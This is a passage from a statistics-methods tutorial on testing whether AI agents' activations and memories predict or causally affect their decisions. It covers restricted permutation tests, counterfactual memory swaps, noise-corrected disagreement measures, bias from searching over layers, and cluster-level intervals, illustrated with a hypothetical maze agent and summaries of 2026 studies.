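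An even better test is possible if the researcher's own software generated one side of the pairing at random. Suppose a program placed a left or right signpost at each junction, and the researcher wants to know whether the activations encode it. She can run the program again to draw thousands of new signpost sequences, then check whether the activations predict the real sequence better than the new ones. This works even if both the signposts and the activations drift, provided the signposts did not depend on the agent's behaviour. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a version for experiments where the next stimulus depends on the subject's earlier actions.

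### When the shuffle preserves too much

A shuffle can also be so restricted that it preserves the effect under test, which makes a real link look like chance. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* includes one test where a restriction is useful and another that the same restriction makes meaningless. The study has 499 episodes in which an agent searches a software project for the files relevant to a reported problem. One question was whether the agent moves from file to file along links in the code, such as one file importing another.

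The agent works in a connected part of the project but does not tend to follow links from one file to the next. The density of links among the files it visits is 30.9 times that of random sets of files of the same size, which by itself would suggest that the agent follows links. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the files within each episode, they found that consecutive files were directly linked only 0.94 times as often in the real order as in the shuffled ones. This result covers only the 46.2% of the agent's search targets that the researchers could locate in the map of links.

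The same within-episode shuffle cannot test how often the agent returns to something it has already used, because the number of returns is always the number of steps minus the number of distinct items. In the sequence A, B, A, A, C, for example, two of the five steps are returns, and reordering the steps does not change that. The agents reused an earlier tool in 79.1% of steps and an earlier file or other search target in 41.6%. Every shuffle reproduces these figures, so p = 1 regardless of how the agent chose. Order does affect immediate repetition, and agents repeated the same target in consecutive steps 1.83 times as often as in the shuffled episodes. For tools, the ratio was only 1.02.

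So a p-value of 1 can mean either that the probe uses a shortcut or that the test could never have rejected the null hypothesis. For the probe that recognised only the maze, the p-value correctly showed that the probe had no information about particular turns within a maze. It would not show whether the agent's knowledge of the maze governs its general preference for left or right, because shuffling within mazes preserves that relationship.

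A restricted shuffle can also hide part of a real effect. Papadopoulos and Psannis built an agent that ignored the others and cooperated with a slowly changing probability. Its actions influenced the learners in the same game through a public count of how many agents had cooperated. Permuting within blocks detected this influence in 43.17% of pairs, compared with 57.50% for ordinary permutation on the last 4,000 rounds. Part of the influence came through the slow change, which the block shuffle preserves and therefore treats as part of the null.

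The result was different when they added a fast link by making one agent copy the other's previous action in a small share of rounds. When that share was 4%, permuting within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, and dropping the early rounds detected 48.5%. Researchers can therefore use short blocks if they expect a memory to act over a few steps, but should swap complete sequences if they expect it to act gradually over a whole episode.

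Planting a known effect in the data shows whether a test using the chosen shuffle can detect it. In the public goods game, ordinary permutation on the full runs flagged 100% of pairs at every link strength, including zero. Permutation within blocks flagged 3% with no link, 18% when the agent copied 1% of actions, 39.5% at 2% and 100% at 8%. The maze researcher can also plant an effect by shuffling her log once under the chosen rule to remove the link, then replacing a small random share of the probe's predictions with the correct turns. Repeating this many times shows how large an effect must be for her test to usually find it. If the shuffled scores barely vary or the test misses effects she would care about, the rule is too strict for her data.

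## Shuffled histories and states as interventions

Shuffling a finished log can't change any decision in it. To find out whether a memory affects what the agent does, the maze researcher has to give the agent a different memory, run it again and compare its decisions.

Suppose she builds a second maze agent that writes notes as it explores and reads them before every turn. In each of 80 episodes, she saves the complete state at one junction, including the notes, so that she can restart the agent from there as often as she likes. She needs four kinds of run from each saved state.

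| Run | Notes the agent receives | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Its own | The decision to compare with |
| Repeated | Its own again, with fresh sampling | How often the decision changes by chance |
| Irrelevant change | Its own, with as many words altered but none that bear on this turn | How often any edit of that size changes the decision |
| Mismatched | Notes from another episode, which point to the other turn | How often different advice changes the decision |

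Suppose the turn differs from the intact run in 12% of the repeated runs, 15% of the runs with an irrelevant change and 45% of the mismatched runs. The 45% overstates the influence of the notes, because only about 30 percentage points of it depend on what the notes recommend. Most of the other 15 or so are sampling noise.

The mismatched notes must give the opposite turn from the originals. If she picked them at random and half gave the same turn as the originals, even an agent that always followed its notes would change only half its turns.

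Repeated runs from one saved moment still count as one episode. The researcher should use each episode's notes as a replacement only once, because ten runs that receive the same unusual notes will tend to change together.

### Four ways to alter a record of past results

ReplayLens, a method from Xu and colleagues, applies this idea to agents that store the results of past actions. The results are stored as records in an ordered list, each with an action's name and the score it earned. The researcher alters the list, rebuilds the agent's memory from it and asks the agent the same question again.

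In a history of two records, action A scored 0.9 and action B scored 0.1. Without any intervention, three simple agents would all choose A. One picks the action with the best average score, another picks the action listed first, and a third prefers the name "A". The four interventions distinguish these agents.

| Intervention | Records | Best average | First record | Prefers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
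| None | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Outcome reassignment: swap the scores | A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Pair transport: move intact records | B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | B | A |
| Consistent renaming: new names in the records and in the later choice | X 0.9, Y 0.1 | X, which is A | X, which is A | No "A" to prefer |
| Key-slot reassignment: move the names over unchanged scores | B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | B | A |

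The last intervention changes both the score attached to each name and the name's position, so it can't by itself distinguish the first two agents.

To measure how much decisions depend on the names in the records, Xu and colleagues renamed the four actions in those records and left the later menu unchanged. Of the 24 possible orders, they used the nine that leave no action in its original place: BADC, BCDA, BDAC, CADB, CDAB, CDBA, DABC, DCAB and DCBA.

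A permutation test would also have to include the other 15 orders. The nine rearrangements serve only to estimate how much decisions change when every name changes, and including orders that leave some names in place would dilute that estimate.

Xu and colleagues first tried the interventions on simple memory rules whose workings they knew. Each percentage below is the share of later decisions that changed.

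| Memory rule | Actions renamed in the records only | Scores reassigned | Intact records moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Counts how often each action appears | 66.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Combines each action with its score, in any order | 66.6% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Depends on the order of the records | 66.7% | 0% | 9.0% |

Renaming alone gives almost the same result for the last three rules, including one that never uses the scores. A researcher who tried only renaming might conclude that a simple counter had learned from its results.

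A result of 0% doesn't prove that the memory stayed the same. In a blind test on other rules, the method missed a rule whose stored state had changed, because the change was too small to switch enough decisions.

### Identical decisions from different memories

Xu and colleagues next trained two kinds of memory to choose the action with the highest total score after subtracting 0.5 from each score. Each history had 32 records, in four blocks of eight with one action per block. The best action scored between 0.78 and 0.94 each time, and the others scored between 0.06 and 0.22. One memory kept a running total for each action, and the other was a small recurrent network that updated 16 numbers after every record.

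They trained five pairs of these memories and tested each pair on 96 new histories. Within a pair, the two memories led to the same action every time, both after reading the records and when empty. Any measure of accuracy would therefore give them the same score.

They then moved intact records to new positions. This leaves every total unchanged, so the additive memory changed none of its decisions. The recurrent networks changed 74%, 54%, 65%, 68% and 80% of theirs. Picking one of the four actions at random would change 75% of decisions, so some networks' choices after the move had little or no connection to their original choices.

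These percentages come from 48 histories per pair, each rearranged in five ways, giving 240 decisions. The intervals are computed by resampling histories. For the network that changed 54% of its decisions, the 95% interval is 43% to 64%. Treating all 240 decisions as independent would give 47% to 60%. Every history was rearranged in the same five ways, so neither interval accounts for variation from the choice of those five.

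### 13,824 decisions from 48 streams

The nominal sample size was much larger in the tests on rules with known workings. Xu and colleagues simulated 48 independent streams of tasks. Each stream had six settings with 48 later tasks in each, so every condition produced 48 × 6 × 48 = 13,824 decisions. They give the sample size for inference as 48 because all 288 decisions in a stream depend on the same stored history. Treating those decisions as independent could make the standard error up to 17 times too small.

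In one of these tests, the memory rule's choice depended only on the setting, so it gave the same answer to all 48 tasks in each setting. Each stream therefore contributed six distinct choices rather than 288. Applying nine renamings multiplied the number of rows but added no streams. The intervals come from resampling whole streams 20,000 times.

### Correcting for decoding noise

Because a language model's answers vary between calls, some decisions change even if an intervention does nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore call the model twice in each condition. If c and e are two conditions, their corrected measure is

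T = (disagreement between c and e) − ½ × (disagreement within c + disagreement within e).

The first term averages the four comparisons between a call in c and a call in e. Each of the other two terms compares the two calls within one condition.

Suppose the maze agent turns left 70% of the time in both conditions. Two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, whether or not they come from the same condition, so T averages 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. If the mismatched notes reduce the probability of a left turn to 30%, the probability of disagreement between conditions rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and T averages 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16.

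That 0.16 is not the share of decisions that the notes changed, since the probability of turning left fell by 40 percentage points. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a in the two conditions, the average of T is

½ × Σ [p(a) − q(a)]².

T equals the share of changed decisions only when the agent always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a noisier agent, T is smaller than the shift in probabilities, so comparing T between a noisy model and a consistent one can be misleading. Single values of T also vary a lot, so researchers should average T over many tasks. For example, if both conditions happen to produce one left and one right turn, T is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

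### ReplayLens on language models

In the main test with a language model, GPT-6 Astra saw 24 records of earlier choices and their scores, then chose among four strategies for selecting training data for a classifier. Xu and colleagues constructed the histories so that simple rules, such as choosing the most frequent strategy or the one with the best average score, would lead to different choices. The test used 48 streams and two calls per condition.

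| Change to the records | T |
|---|---|
| Scores reassigned | 0.807 |
| Intact records moved | 0.000 |
| Names moved over unchanged scores | 0.766 |
| Strategies renamed in the records and the menu | 0.000 |
| Strategies renamed in the records only | 1.000 |

The results were the same whether the strategies had readable names or meaningless labels. The model chose the strategy with the best average score every time, including after the scores moved. The next-best match for its choices, a rule of choosing the highest total score, agreed with them less than two-thirds of the time.

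Even if none of the 48 streams showed any change when the records moved, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of streams with a change would be 6%.

Strategy names had some influence when the scores were hidden. Renaming the strategies in both places then gave a T of 0.125 for readable names and −0.003 for meaningless labels. An intervention that has no effect on a full history may therefore have one when part of the history is missing.

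A changed decision is not necessarily worse. One memory system kept 16 entries and discarded the oldest, so loading the same events in a different order changed which entries it kept. T was 0.570 on the test streams, but the average score fell only from 0.673 to 0.668.

The damage can be much greater when an agent plans from false records. In 48 planning tasks, GPT-6 Astra began with eight measured configurations of a machine-learning system, tested three more and submitted one. Reassigning the starting scores among the configurations lowered the final test score from 0.618 to 0.359, so the three new results were not enough to correct the error. Moving the records while keeping each score with its configuration left the final score at 0.617. A random search that started from the same false scores, tested three configurations and submitted the one with the best recorded score reached 0.443.

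In 24 debugging tasks, reassigned scores changed the first patch the agent tried 60% of the time but its final patch only 17% of the time. The share of hidden tests passed fell from 100% to 87.5%. The agent saw test results as it worked, which probably helped it correct many of the bad first patches. Measuring only the first decision would have exaggerated the effect on the outcome.

### Following the part of memory that matters

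An agent that reacts to every edit will look as if it depends heavily on its memory. The score that Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, uses to prevent this is

score = P(correct new action | decisive information changed) − P(unnecessary change | irrelevant information changed).

An agent that never reacts scores 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that switches correctly when the decisive information changes, but also switches whenever anything else changes, scores 1 − 1 = 0. Only an agent that follows the decisive information and ignores the rest scores 1. "Causal" here means that the experimenter changed the prompt and then observed the action. Jia makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

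In one of Jia's experiments, two models chose among six actions. Both chose correctly every time when they saw either the full description of an event or only its decisive field. When they saw only the surface details, they were right 3.3% of the time. When the decisive field came from a different event, accuracy was 0.8% for one model and 1.7% for the other.

The first of these models, gpt-5.4-mini, took the action that the mismatched field prescribed in 95.8% of cases, so the mismatch didn't simply confuse it. However, the decisive field contained the code for an action, so this experiment mainly shows that the models follow a visible instruction. It is weaker evidence about memories that an agent has to interpret.

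Jia's larger benchmark has 57,816 scored answers, but the main analysis uses its seven datasets as the independent units. The agents with structured memory beat the comparison agents on all seven, which gives p = 1/128 (about 0.008) in a one-sided sign test.

An agent can respond to the right part of its memory and still act in the wrong direction. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot that picks up a block and must later return it to the tray it came from. By then both trays are empty, so the robot can't tell from its camera which one is correct. They created 64 pairs of histories, with both histories in each pair ending in exactly the same scene, and ran the robot's control network with each memory under the same random seeds.

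The robot's movement changed in all 64 pairs, and it headed for the correct tray in 72.9% of decisions. But it chose correctly for both memories under all three seeds in only 20 pairs. In a second task, swapping two blocks among three trays, the movement again changed in all 24 pairs, but the robot chose the same tray under both memories every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Measuring only whether the action changed would have given both tasks 100%.

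The failures in the first task were concentrated at one of four target positions, where the robot was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 87% to 98% at the others. The pair is a reasonable unit of analysis for claims about these four positions, but for claims about new positions the sample size would be four.

In experiments on a physical robot, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the random seed altered the planned joint positions by 0.067 radians on average, while swapping the memory altered them by 0.008. If they had compared one run per memory, each with a different seed, the difference would have been mostly sampling noise.

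### Swaps that leave the link in place

A shuffle can move every record and still preserve part of the relationship under test. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six agents answer questions together; two hold useful evidence and four hold distracting passages. Each agent keeps a record of how useful it was to consult each of the six, including itself. To test whether these records help because they belong to the right agents, Chu and colleagues reassigned each of an agent's five records about its peers to a different peer and left the record about itself unchanged.

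Of the 144 records about evidence holders, 47 (32.6%) still belonged to an evidence holder afterwards. This is about what the rule should produce:

1. There are 12 runs, six agents and two evidence holders, which gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 records.
2. In each run, both evidence holders have a record about themselves that never moves. That leaves 24 records in place.
3. Each of the four other agents has two records about evidence holders, 96 in all. Each has a 1 in 4 chance of moving to the other evidence holder, so about 24 stay with the same role.
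4. An evidence holder's record about the other evidence holder has to move to an agent with a distracting passage, so none of these stay with the role.

The expected total is 48. The shuffle changed the identity attached to every peer record but often preserved the role that made the peer useful.

This weakens any conclusion from a null result. With Qwen3-32B, intact memory reduced a measure of poor consultation choices by 7.4% compared with shuffled memory (interval 2.5% to 12.3%). With Gemma-4-31B-it, the estimated reduction was 4.7%, but the interval ran from an 11.2% reduction to a 1.8% increase. The second result may be uncertain partly because a third of the links survived. Chu and colleagues call the control a partial disruption. In a later experiment, they moved the evidence itself to agents that had held distracting passages, so that no old evidence holder kept its role. Researchers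 can avoid the problem by counting the surviving links before running any agents and by forbidding moves within the same role.

Activation patching can miss a link for a similar reason. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal and shared no best move. They replaced the language model's activations for one grid with those for the other. Patching a single layer changed none of 456 actions, while patching all layers together always changed the action.

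The result for single layers doesn't show that the model ignored the grid, because earlier layers may already have copied the information to other positions in the text, where later layers can still use it. Success with all layers doesn't show where the information is, either. In the main text, Arghal and colleagues report that replacing all layers worked only at the positions describing the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing every layer at that last position also replaces the model's answer, so the action is bound to change.

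The effective sample is also smaller than 456 runs. Arghal and colleagues patched three layers at four sets of positions in both directions, which makes 24 combinations. If they tested every pair of grids with all 24, there were only 19 pairs. The 95% upper limit on the share of pairs with any change would then be 15%, compared with 0.7% if all 456 runs were independent.

Shuffling parts of a memory separately can show which part an agent uses. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates websites and retrieves recordings of earlier tasks. Each recording has a key, which the system uses to find it, and a value, which is its content. The study compared four conditions on 100 decisions: the original recordings, no recordings, shuffled recordings from similar websites, and the original keys with shuffled content. The original recordings worked best. Shuffled recordings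 kept a little of the benefit, and shuffling only the content removed most of it, so finding the right key was not enough without the matching content.

They chose these decisions because the agent had failed them without memory, which guarantees a poor result for the condition with no recordings and exaggerates the benefit of memory in general. They also switched off a filter that rejects irrelevant recordings. In a separate test with the filter on, the share of recordings that reached the agent fell from 86% to 35% when irrelevant ones replaced the originals. With the filter on, an agent that had recognised the mismatch could therefore appear not to use its memory.

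### Shuffled labels and matched random directions

A researcher can also use a linear probe to intervene on activations. The probe defines a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of that direction to the agent's activations may make the agent turn left instead of right. *What Would Falsify It?* compares such a direction with the two controls described earlier: probes refitted to shuffled labels and matched random directions.

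Shuffled-label directions test whether the fitting procedure alone produces a push that changes the agent's behaviour. Matched random directions involve no fitting, and their components have the same covariance as the real activations, so they test whether a push of the same length along any typical direction would also change the behaviour.

The two controls can point in very different directions. Suppose activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated axes. A matched random direction lies mostly along the first axis, because its components also have standard deviations in the ratio 10 to 1. For a least-squares probe with shuffled labels, the ratio is reversed because the random error in a coefficient is largest where the input varies least, so the probe's direction lies mostly along the second axis.

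A push of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the wide axis but a whole standard deviation along the narrow one. The shuffled-label push therefore takes the activations much further from their usual range, which may itself change behaviour. But if the probe's direction is the average activation before left turns minus the average before right turns, shuffling the labels produces directions with roughly the same covariance pattern as the activations, and the two controls are nearly the same.

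The real direction should have a larger effect than both the matched random directions and the shuffled-label directions. If it beats only the matched random directions, the fitting procedure produces disruptive directions whatever the labels are. If it beats only the shuffled-label directions, the agent may be easy to sway along any direction in which its activations usually vary. Each comparison needs many random draws. It also helps to report both the length of each push and its size in standard deviations along its own direction.

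### Unnatural inputs

The main objection to all these experiments is that a mismatched memory may be unlike anything the agent has encountered before. The agent's decision might change because the input is strange, even if the memory does not affect its decisions in ordinary runs.

This objection applies to the recurrent networks in ReplayLens. In every history they trained on, the records came in blocks of eight about the same action. Moving the records probably broke up those blocks, so the 54% to 80% of decisions that changed may have done so because the arrangement was unfamiliar. Reordering a stored memory would still be a serious risk, but the changes would not show that the networks relied on order in any useful sense. Xu and colleagues also trained a network of the same kind on rearranged histories. Moving records affected that network less, but it did not learn the task well enough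 to meet their standard.

Several controls partly address the objection, and the robot study used most of them. Both histories in each pair came from movements that belong to the task, so the robot could have formed either memory naturally. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory during ordinary runs of two robot control networks. When the replacement was a reconstruction of the robot's own history, the robot still succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one network and 47 of 48 with the other, so the replacement procedure did little harm.

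When the new history came from an episode with the opposite target, both networks failed in all 48 runs, each time sending the robot to the target that the new history indicated. General disturbance would more likely have produced hesitation or scattered errors, so the direction of the change is stronger evidence than its frequency. Erasing the memory of one of these networks was also disruptive, but it sent the robot towards the other episode's target 58 percentage points less often at an early stage and 67 points less often at a later one.

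Zhang and colleagues also varied an irrelevant part of the history by sending the robot along one of two detours. The whole 90% interval for the detour's effect on correct choices lay within 10 percentage points of zero, which met their criterion for showing that the detour made little difference.

Arghal and colleagues ran a comparable control for patching. When both grids called for the same move, replacing the activations left the action unchanged in all 144 runs. This shows that patching doesn't generally break the model. But in those runs the patched-in activations corresponded to the same move as the model's other activations, so the control can't rule out a disturbance that arises only when the two correspond to different moves.

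The maze researcher can reduce the problem by taking replacement notes from another episode in the same maze, at the same junction, where a different earlier route makes the other turn correct. The agent could then have written either set of notes before reaching that junction. Her result will still describe moments she selected because the two sets of notes pointed to different turns. To estimate how often the notes determine the agent's turn, she would need a sample of ordinary episodes.

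## A complete analysis from log to reported result

The maze researcher can now replace "accuracy 0.60, n = 2,000" with a result that her log supports. She first writes down her claim that, in an average maze from her generator, the saved activations carry information about the coming turn beyond what the agent's habits in that maze and at that step predict. Because the claim covers more than the eight mazes she ran, she treats each maze as the independent unit.

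She fitted the probe on separate episodes from the same eight mazes and then froze it. Her result will therefore apply to mazes where the probe was fitted on other episodes.

### From 2,000 decisions to eight gaps

Her shuffle swaps whole sequences of turns between episodes of the same maze, which preserves the agent's habits at each step. Because the probe is frozen, she can calculate the average result of these swaps exactly:

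1. For each maze, draw up a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each row is an episode that supplies the probe's predictions, and each column is an episode that supplies the turns.
2. In each of the 100 cells, enter the share of the 25 junctions at which the predictions and turns agree.
3. Average the ten diagonal cells, where predictions and turns come from the same episode. This is the maze's real accuracy.
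4. Average all 100 cells. This is the mean over every possible swap, because an episode is equally likely to receive any of the ten sequences, including its own.
5. Subtract the average in step 4 from the accuracy in step 3 to get the maze's gap.

In maze F below, the 10 diagonal cells average 0.66 and the other 90 average 0.527. The null mean is (10 × 0.66 + 90 × 0.527)/100 = 0.54, so the diagonal mean exceeds it by 0.12.

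| Maze | Accuracy | Null mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| F | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| G | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Comparing accuracy with 0.50 would have been misleading in several mazes. Maze G has the second-highest accuracy, but nearly all of it comes from habits that every run there shares. In maze A the probe does worse than guessing because it tends to predict the direction the agent usually avoids, yet its accuracy is still above its null mean.

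*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives some evidence that such a shuffle preserves the relationship between labels and their position in the sequence, as it should. Its control probes were trained on labels shuffled between examples as whole sequences, and they scored within 0.003 of a baseline that uses only position.

The eight gaps have a standard deviation of 0.042, so the standard error of their mean is 0.042/√8 = 0.015. The t multiplier for eight clusters is 2.36, so the 95% interval is 0.06 ± 0.035, or 0.025 to 0.095.

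The researcher can do the sign-flip test by hand. The absolute values of the gaps add up to 0.52, and the gaps themselves add up to 0.48. Starting from all positive gaps, making one negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so the sum stays at 0.48 or above only if every gap is positive or only maze C's gap, of size 0.02, is negative. Those two arrangements and the two with every sign reversed are 4 of the 256, so p = 4/256 = 0.016.

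### Why the gap is more precise than the accuracy

The standard error of the raw accuracy was 0.045, three times that of the gap. Mazes with high accuracy also tend to have high null means, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes mazes differ. With the variances of the eight accuracies and null means, and the covariance between them, the formula for a paired difference gives

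0.01634 + 0.01663 − 2 × 0.01560 = 0.00177.

To estimate the raw accuracy as precisely as the gap, she would need about 74 mazes.

She loses this advantage if she subtracts the overall null mean, 0.54, from both ends of the accuracy interval. The interval of 0.49 to 0.71 would then become −0.05 to 0.17. The general rule, as Krishnamachari gives it, is to compute the interval from the paired differences whenever the claim is about a difference.

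### The permutation distribution is not an interval for the gap

She also wants a permutation p-value for the link in these particular episodes. For each of 9,999 shuffles, she draws a new order of the ten sequences in every maze and averages the matching cells. Suppose 95% of the shuffled accuracies lie between 0.52 and 0.56 and none reaches 0.60, so p = 1/10,000.

Every shuffle uses the same eight mazes, so the spread across shuffles doesn't measure how much the gap would change with other mazes. Subtracting the shuffle limits from 0.60 would therefore give too narrow a range for the gap, 0.04 to 0.08. The t interval includes the variation between mazes and is nearly twice as wide.

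If the probe had a gap of 0.48 in one maze and zero in the other seven, the mean gap would again be 0.06, and the permutation p-value would still be tiny. But the t interval would run from −0.08 to 0.20, and the sign-flip p-value would be 1.

Nor does the interval make the shuffle unnecessary, since the shuffling rule determines the null mean behind every gap.

Shuffling only once per maze adds noise to every gap. If a single shuffle of one maze has a standard deviation of 0.03, the variance of the gaps rises on average from 0.00177 to 0.00177 + 0.0009 = 0.00267. The margin of error grows from 0.035 to about 0.043, and the estimate varies by about 0.01 from one shuffle to the next. The t interval remains valid because the differences between mazes include the extra noise, but an interval that treats the shuffled score as a known constant omits it. Averaging 100 shuffles makes the noise negligible,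 and the exact calculation removes it.

For a claim about these eight mazes only, she would resample episodes within each maze and recompute the gap each time. But a resample can contain copies of the same episode, and swapping sequences between copies doesn't break the link. This raises the null mean and lowers the average gap from 0.06 to 0.054. To avoid this error, she can compare the diagonal only with cells that combine two different original episodes, both in the real log and in every resample. The gap in the real log is then 0.067, because the null no longer includes episodes paired with their own turns.

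### Searching over layers, horizons and probe settings

So far she has tested one layer and one lag, both fixed beforehand. Suppose she had tried 40 layers on the test episodes and reported the best. If no layer had a real gap and the estimates had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.015, the highest estimate would average 2.16 standard errors above zero, or 0.032, which is over half the gap she reports. If every layer had a true gap of 0.06, the same bias would raise the highest estimate to 0.092 on average. Trying ten time horizons at each layer would make 400 combinations and raise the bias to about 0.045.

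Neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias. If every two layers had errors with a correlation of 0.9, the factor would be √(1 − 0.9), and the bias for 40 layers would fall to 0.010. She can't look up the right correction, because she doesn't know the correlations, but she can preserve them in a permutation test:

1. Draw one shuffle of the sequences and apply it to every layer, horizon and probe setting.
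2. Repeat every choice that used the test scores, and refit any probe whose fitting used the shuffled labels.
3. Subtract each combination's own null mean from its score and divide by its null standard deviation.
4. Save the largest result, and compare the largest real result with these maxima.

Step 3 puts the combinations on the same scale. A lag of 20 leaves only 400 of the 2,000 pairs, so the shuffled scores at that lag vary more than twice as much as those at lag zero. Without step 3, most of the maxima would come from the lag of 20.

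Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the maximum in this way to compare vision and language models. Earlier work, which often took the best match over all pairs of layers, had reported that the internal representations of the two become more alike as models grow. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances at a high score. They also have wider layers, which inflates some similarity measures even when no maximum is taken. After correction for both, the correlation between one common similarity measure and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on which examples are neighbours stayed near 0.85. In simulations with no real similarity, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

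*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests whether language models internally distinguish famous names from invented ones, and repeats the choice of layer inside each permutation. The models had between 32 and 60 layers, and each comparison used 42 names of each kind. The significance threshold, the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, was an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74. With the same number of names, a single score fixed beforehand would have a threshold of about 0.60. The real scores were 0.95 or higher, well above both thresholds. In a harder test, separating correct from false answers about famous athletes, one probe scored below its own threshold.

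Even a small search over probe settings can change a p-value. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four attention heads, components of a language model that move information between words, all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a copying score. A permutation test gave p = 0.0013. When the test used the best result across three scores and three cutoffs for each shuffle, p rose to 0.0133.

Refitting 40 probes in each of thousands of shuffles can be fast if a probe's held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, as in *Excess Separability* (2026). Once the matrix is known, refitting to shuffled labels takes one multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 permutations over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression.

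### Choosing the layer on other data

The maximum test corrects the p-value but leaves the winning layer's gap and interval inflated. To correct those too, the researcher has to choose the layer using data excluded from the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set alone, then evaluates the chosen layer on separate sets.

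If she has too few episodes for a separate set, she can use nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer again within each training portion and scores it on the portion left out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this with 444 programming tasks and 50 splits. Its AUROC of 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and this variation is a reason to be cautious about claiming that one layer is special.

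Cross-validation still needs the outer split. *ReCast* (2026), which looks for the step that caused an agent's run to fail, keeps each trajectory in one fold and ranks layers by their held-out results. This is a sound way to choose a layer, but the chosen layer's held-out score is the best of several, so an unbiased estimate would need further trajectories.

The bias can be small. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), nested cross-validation estimated it at no more than 0.010 AUROC. A bias of that size hardly matters for a strong signal, but it would equal a sixth of the maze gap.

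Choosing the layer on one set of episodes and scoring it on another removes only part of the selection bias if both sets come from the same eight mazes and the claim is about mazes in general. A layer that happens to suit these mazes will score well in both sets. The researcher could instead choose the layer using seven mazes, score it on the eighth, and repeat this with each maze held out in turn.

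She could also avoid searching for the best layer by averaging activations across several. Sun and Kazakov did this with seven layers spread through their network, and their AUROC of 0.869 was close to the 0.875 of the best single layer. When they compared single layers, the probe on the earliest layer scored 0.205, which they read as 0.795 by reversing its predictions. A researcher who reverses low scores after seeing them has to do the same for every shuffle.

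### Finding where a signal first appears

Finding the first layer above the threshold also involves a search across layers. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (*One Mistake, Three Layers*, 2026) studied a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and probed each of its 48 blocks for the places where molecules bind. To avoid false alarms, an analyst might require three consecutive layers to exceed their 5% thresholds. If layers were independent, this would happen by chance in about 0.5% of searches.

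They measured the actual false-positive rate by permuting labels within each protein, using the same permutation at every layer, and refitting the probes. The three-layer rule found a signal in 12% to 17% of these null runs, because when one layer scores well by chance, its neighbours usually do too. Requiring five layers reduced this to between 4% and 7%. In a simulation with strongly correlated layers, the three-layer rule placed the start of a weak signal at stage 1 when it began at stage 20.

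A researcher who wants to report when an agent's activations first predict its decision should run her own rule on shuffled data and count how often it gives a false positive, because five does not apply to every analysis.

### Reading the gap and its interval together

A gap is large or negligible only relative to a margin, and Krishnamachari advises setting that margin before seeing the data. Suppose the maze researcher decided that an average gap below 0.02 would not matter.

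| Interval for the gap | Estimated gap | Example | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Large | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | States and decisions are linked, and the size of the link is well known |
| Narrow | Negligible | 0.005 (−0.005 to 0.015) | Any average link that this shuffle can break is too small to matter |
| Wide | Large | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) | The average link could be absent or strong, even if the permutation p-value is small. More mazes are needed |
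| Wide | Negligible | 0.005 (−0.095 to 0.105) | The experiment is inconclusive and is no evidence that the link is absent |

Her actual interval, 0.025 to 0.095, falls between the first and third rows. The whole interval lies above 0.02, so the average gap is probably large enough to matter, but the interval's upper end is nearly four times its lower end.

Before drawing the conclusion in the second row, she should add a known effect to the data to check that her test can detect it.

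### What evalci covers

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that can do part of this analysis. The library takes a table with one row per test item and computes intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and sample sizes. One function resamples whole clusters. The paired sign-flip test uses every combination of signs when there are 12 items or fewer.

The maze researcher could therefore enter each maze as an item, with its accuracy and null mean as the scores of two "models", and get p = 0.016. But the accompanying interval comes from a bootstrap, which would give about 0.033 to 0.087 with eight mazes, so she should replace it with the t interval.

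The paper doesn't describe a t interval for small numbers of clusters or separate levels for environments and episodes. It also doesn't describe functions for swapping whole sequences, refitting a probe or taking the maximum over layers. These parts need custom code, though for a frozen probe that code is just the ten-by-ten tables and a loop over shuffles.

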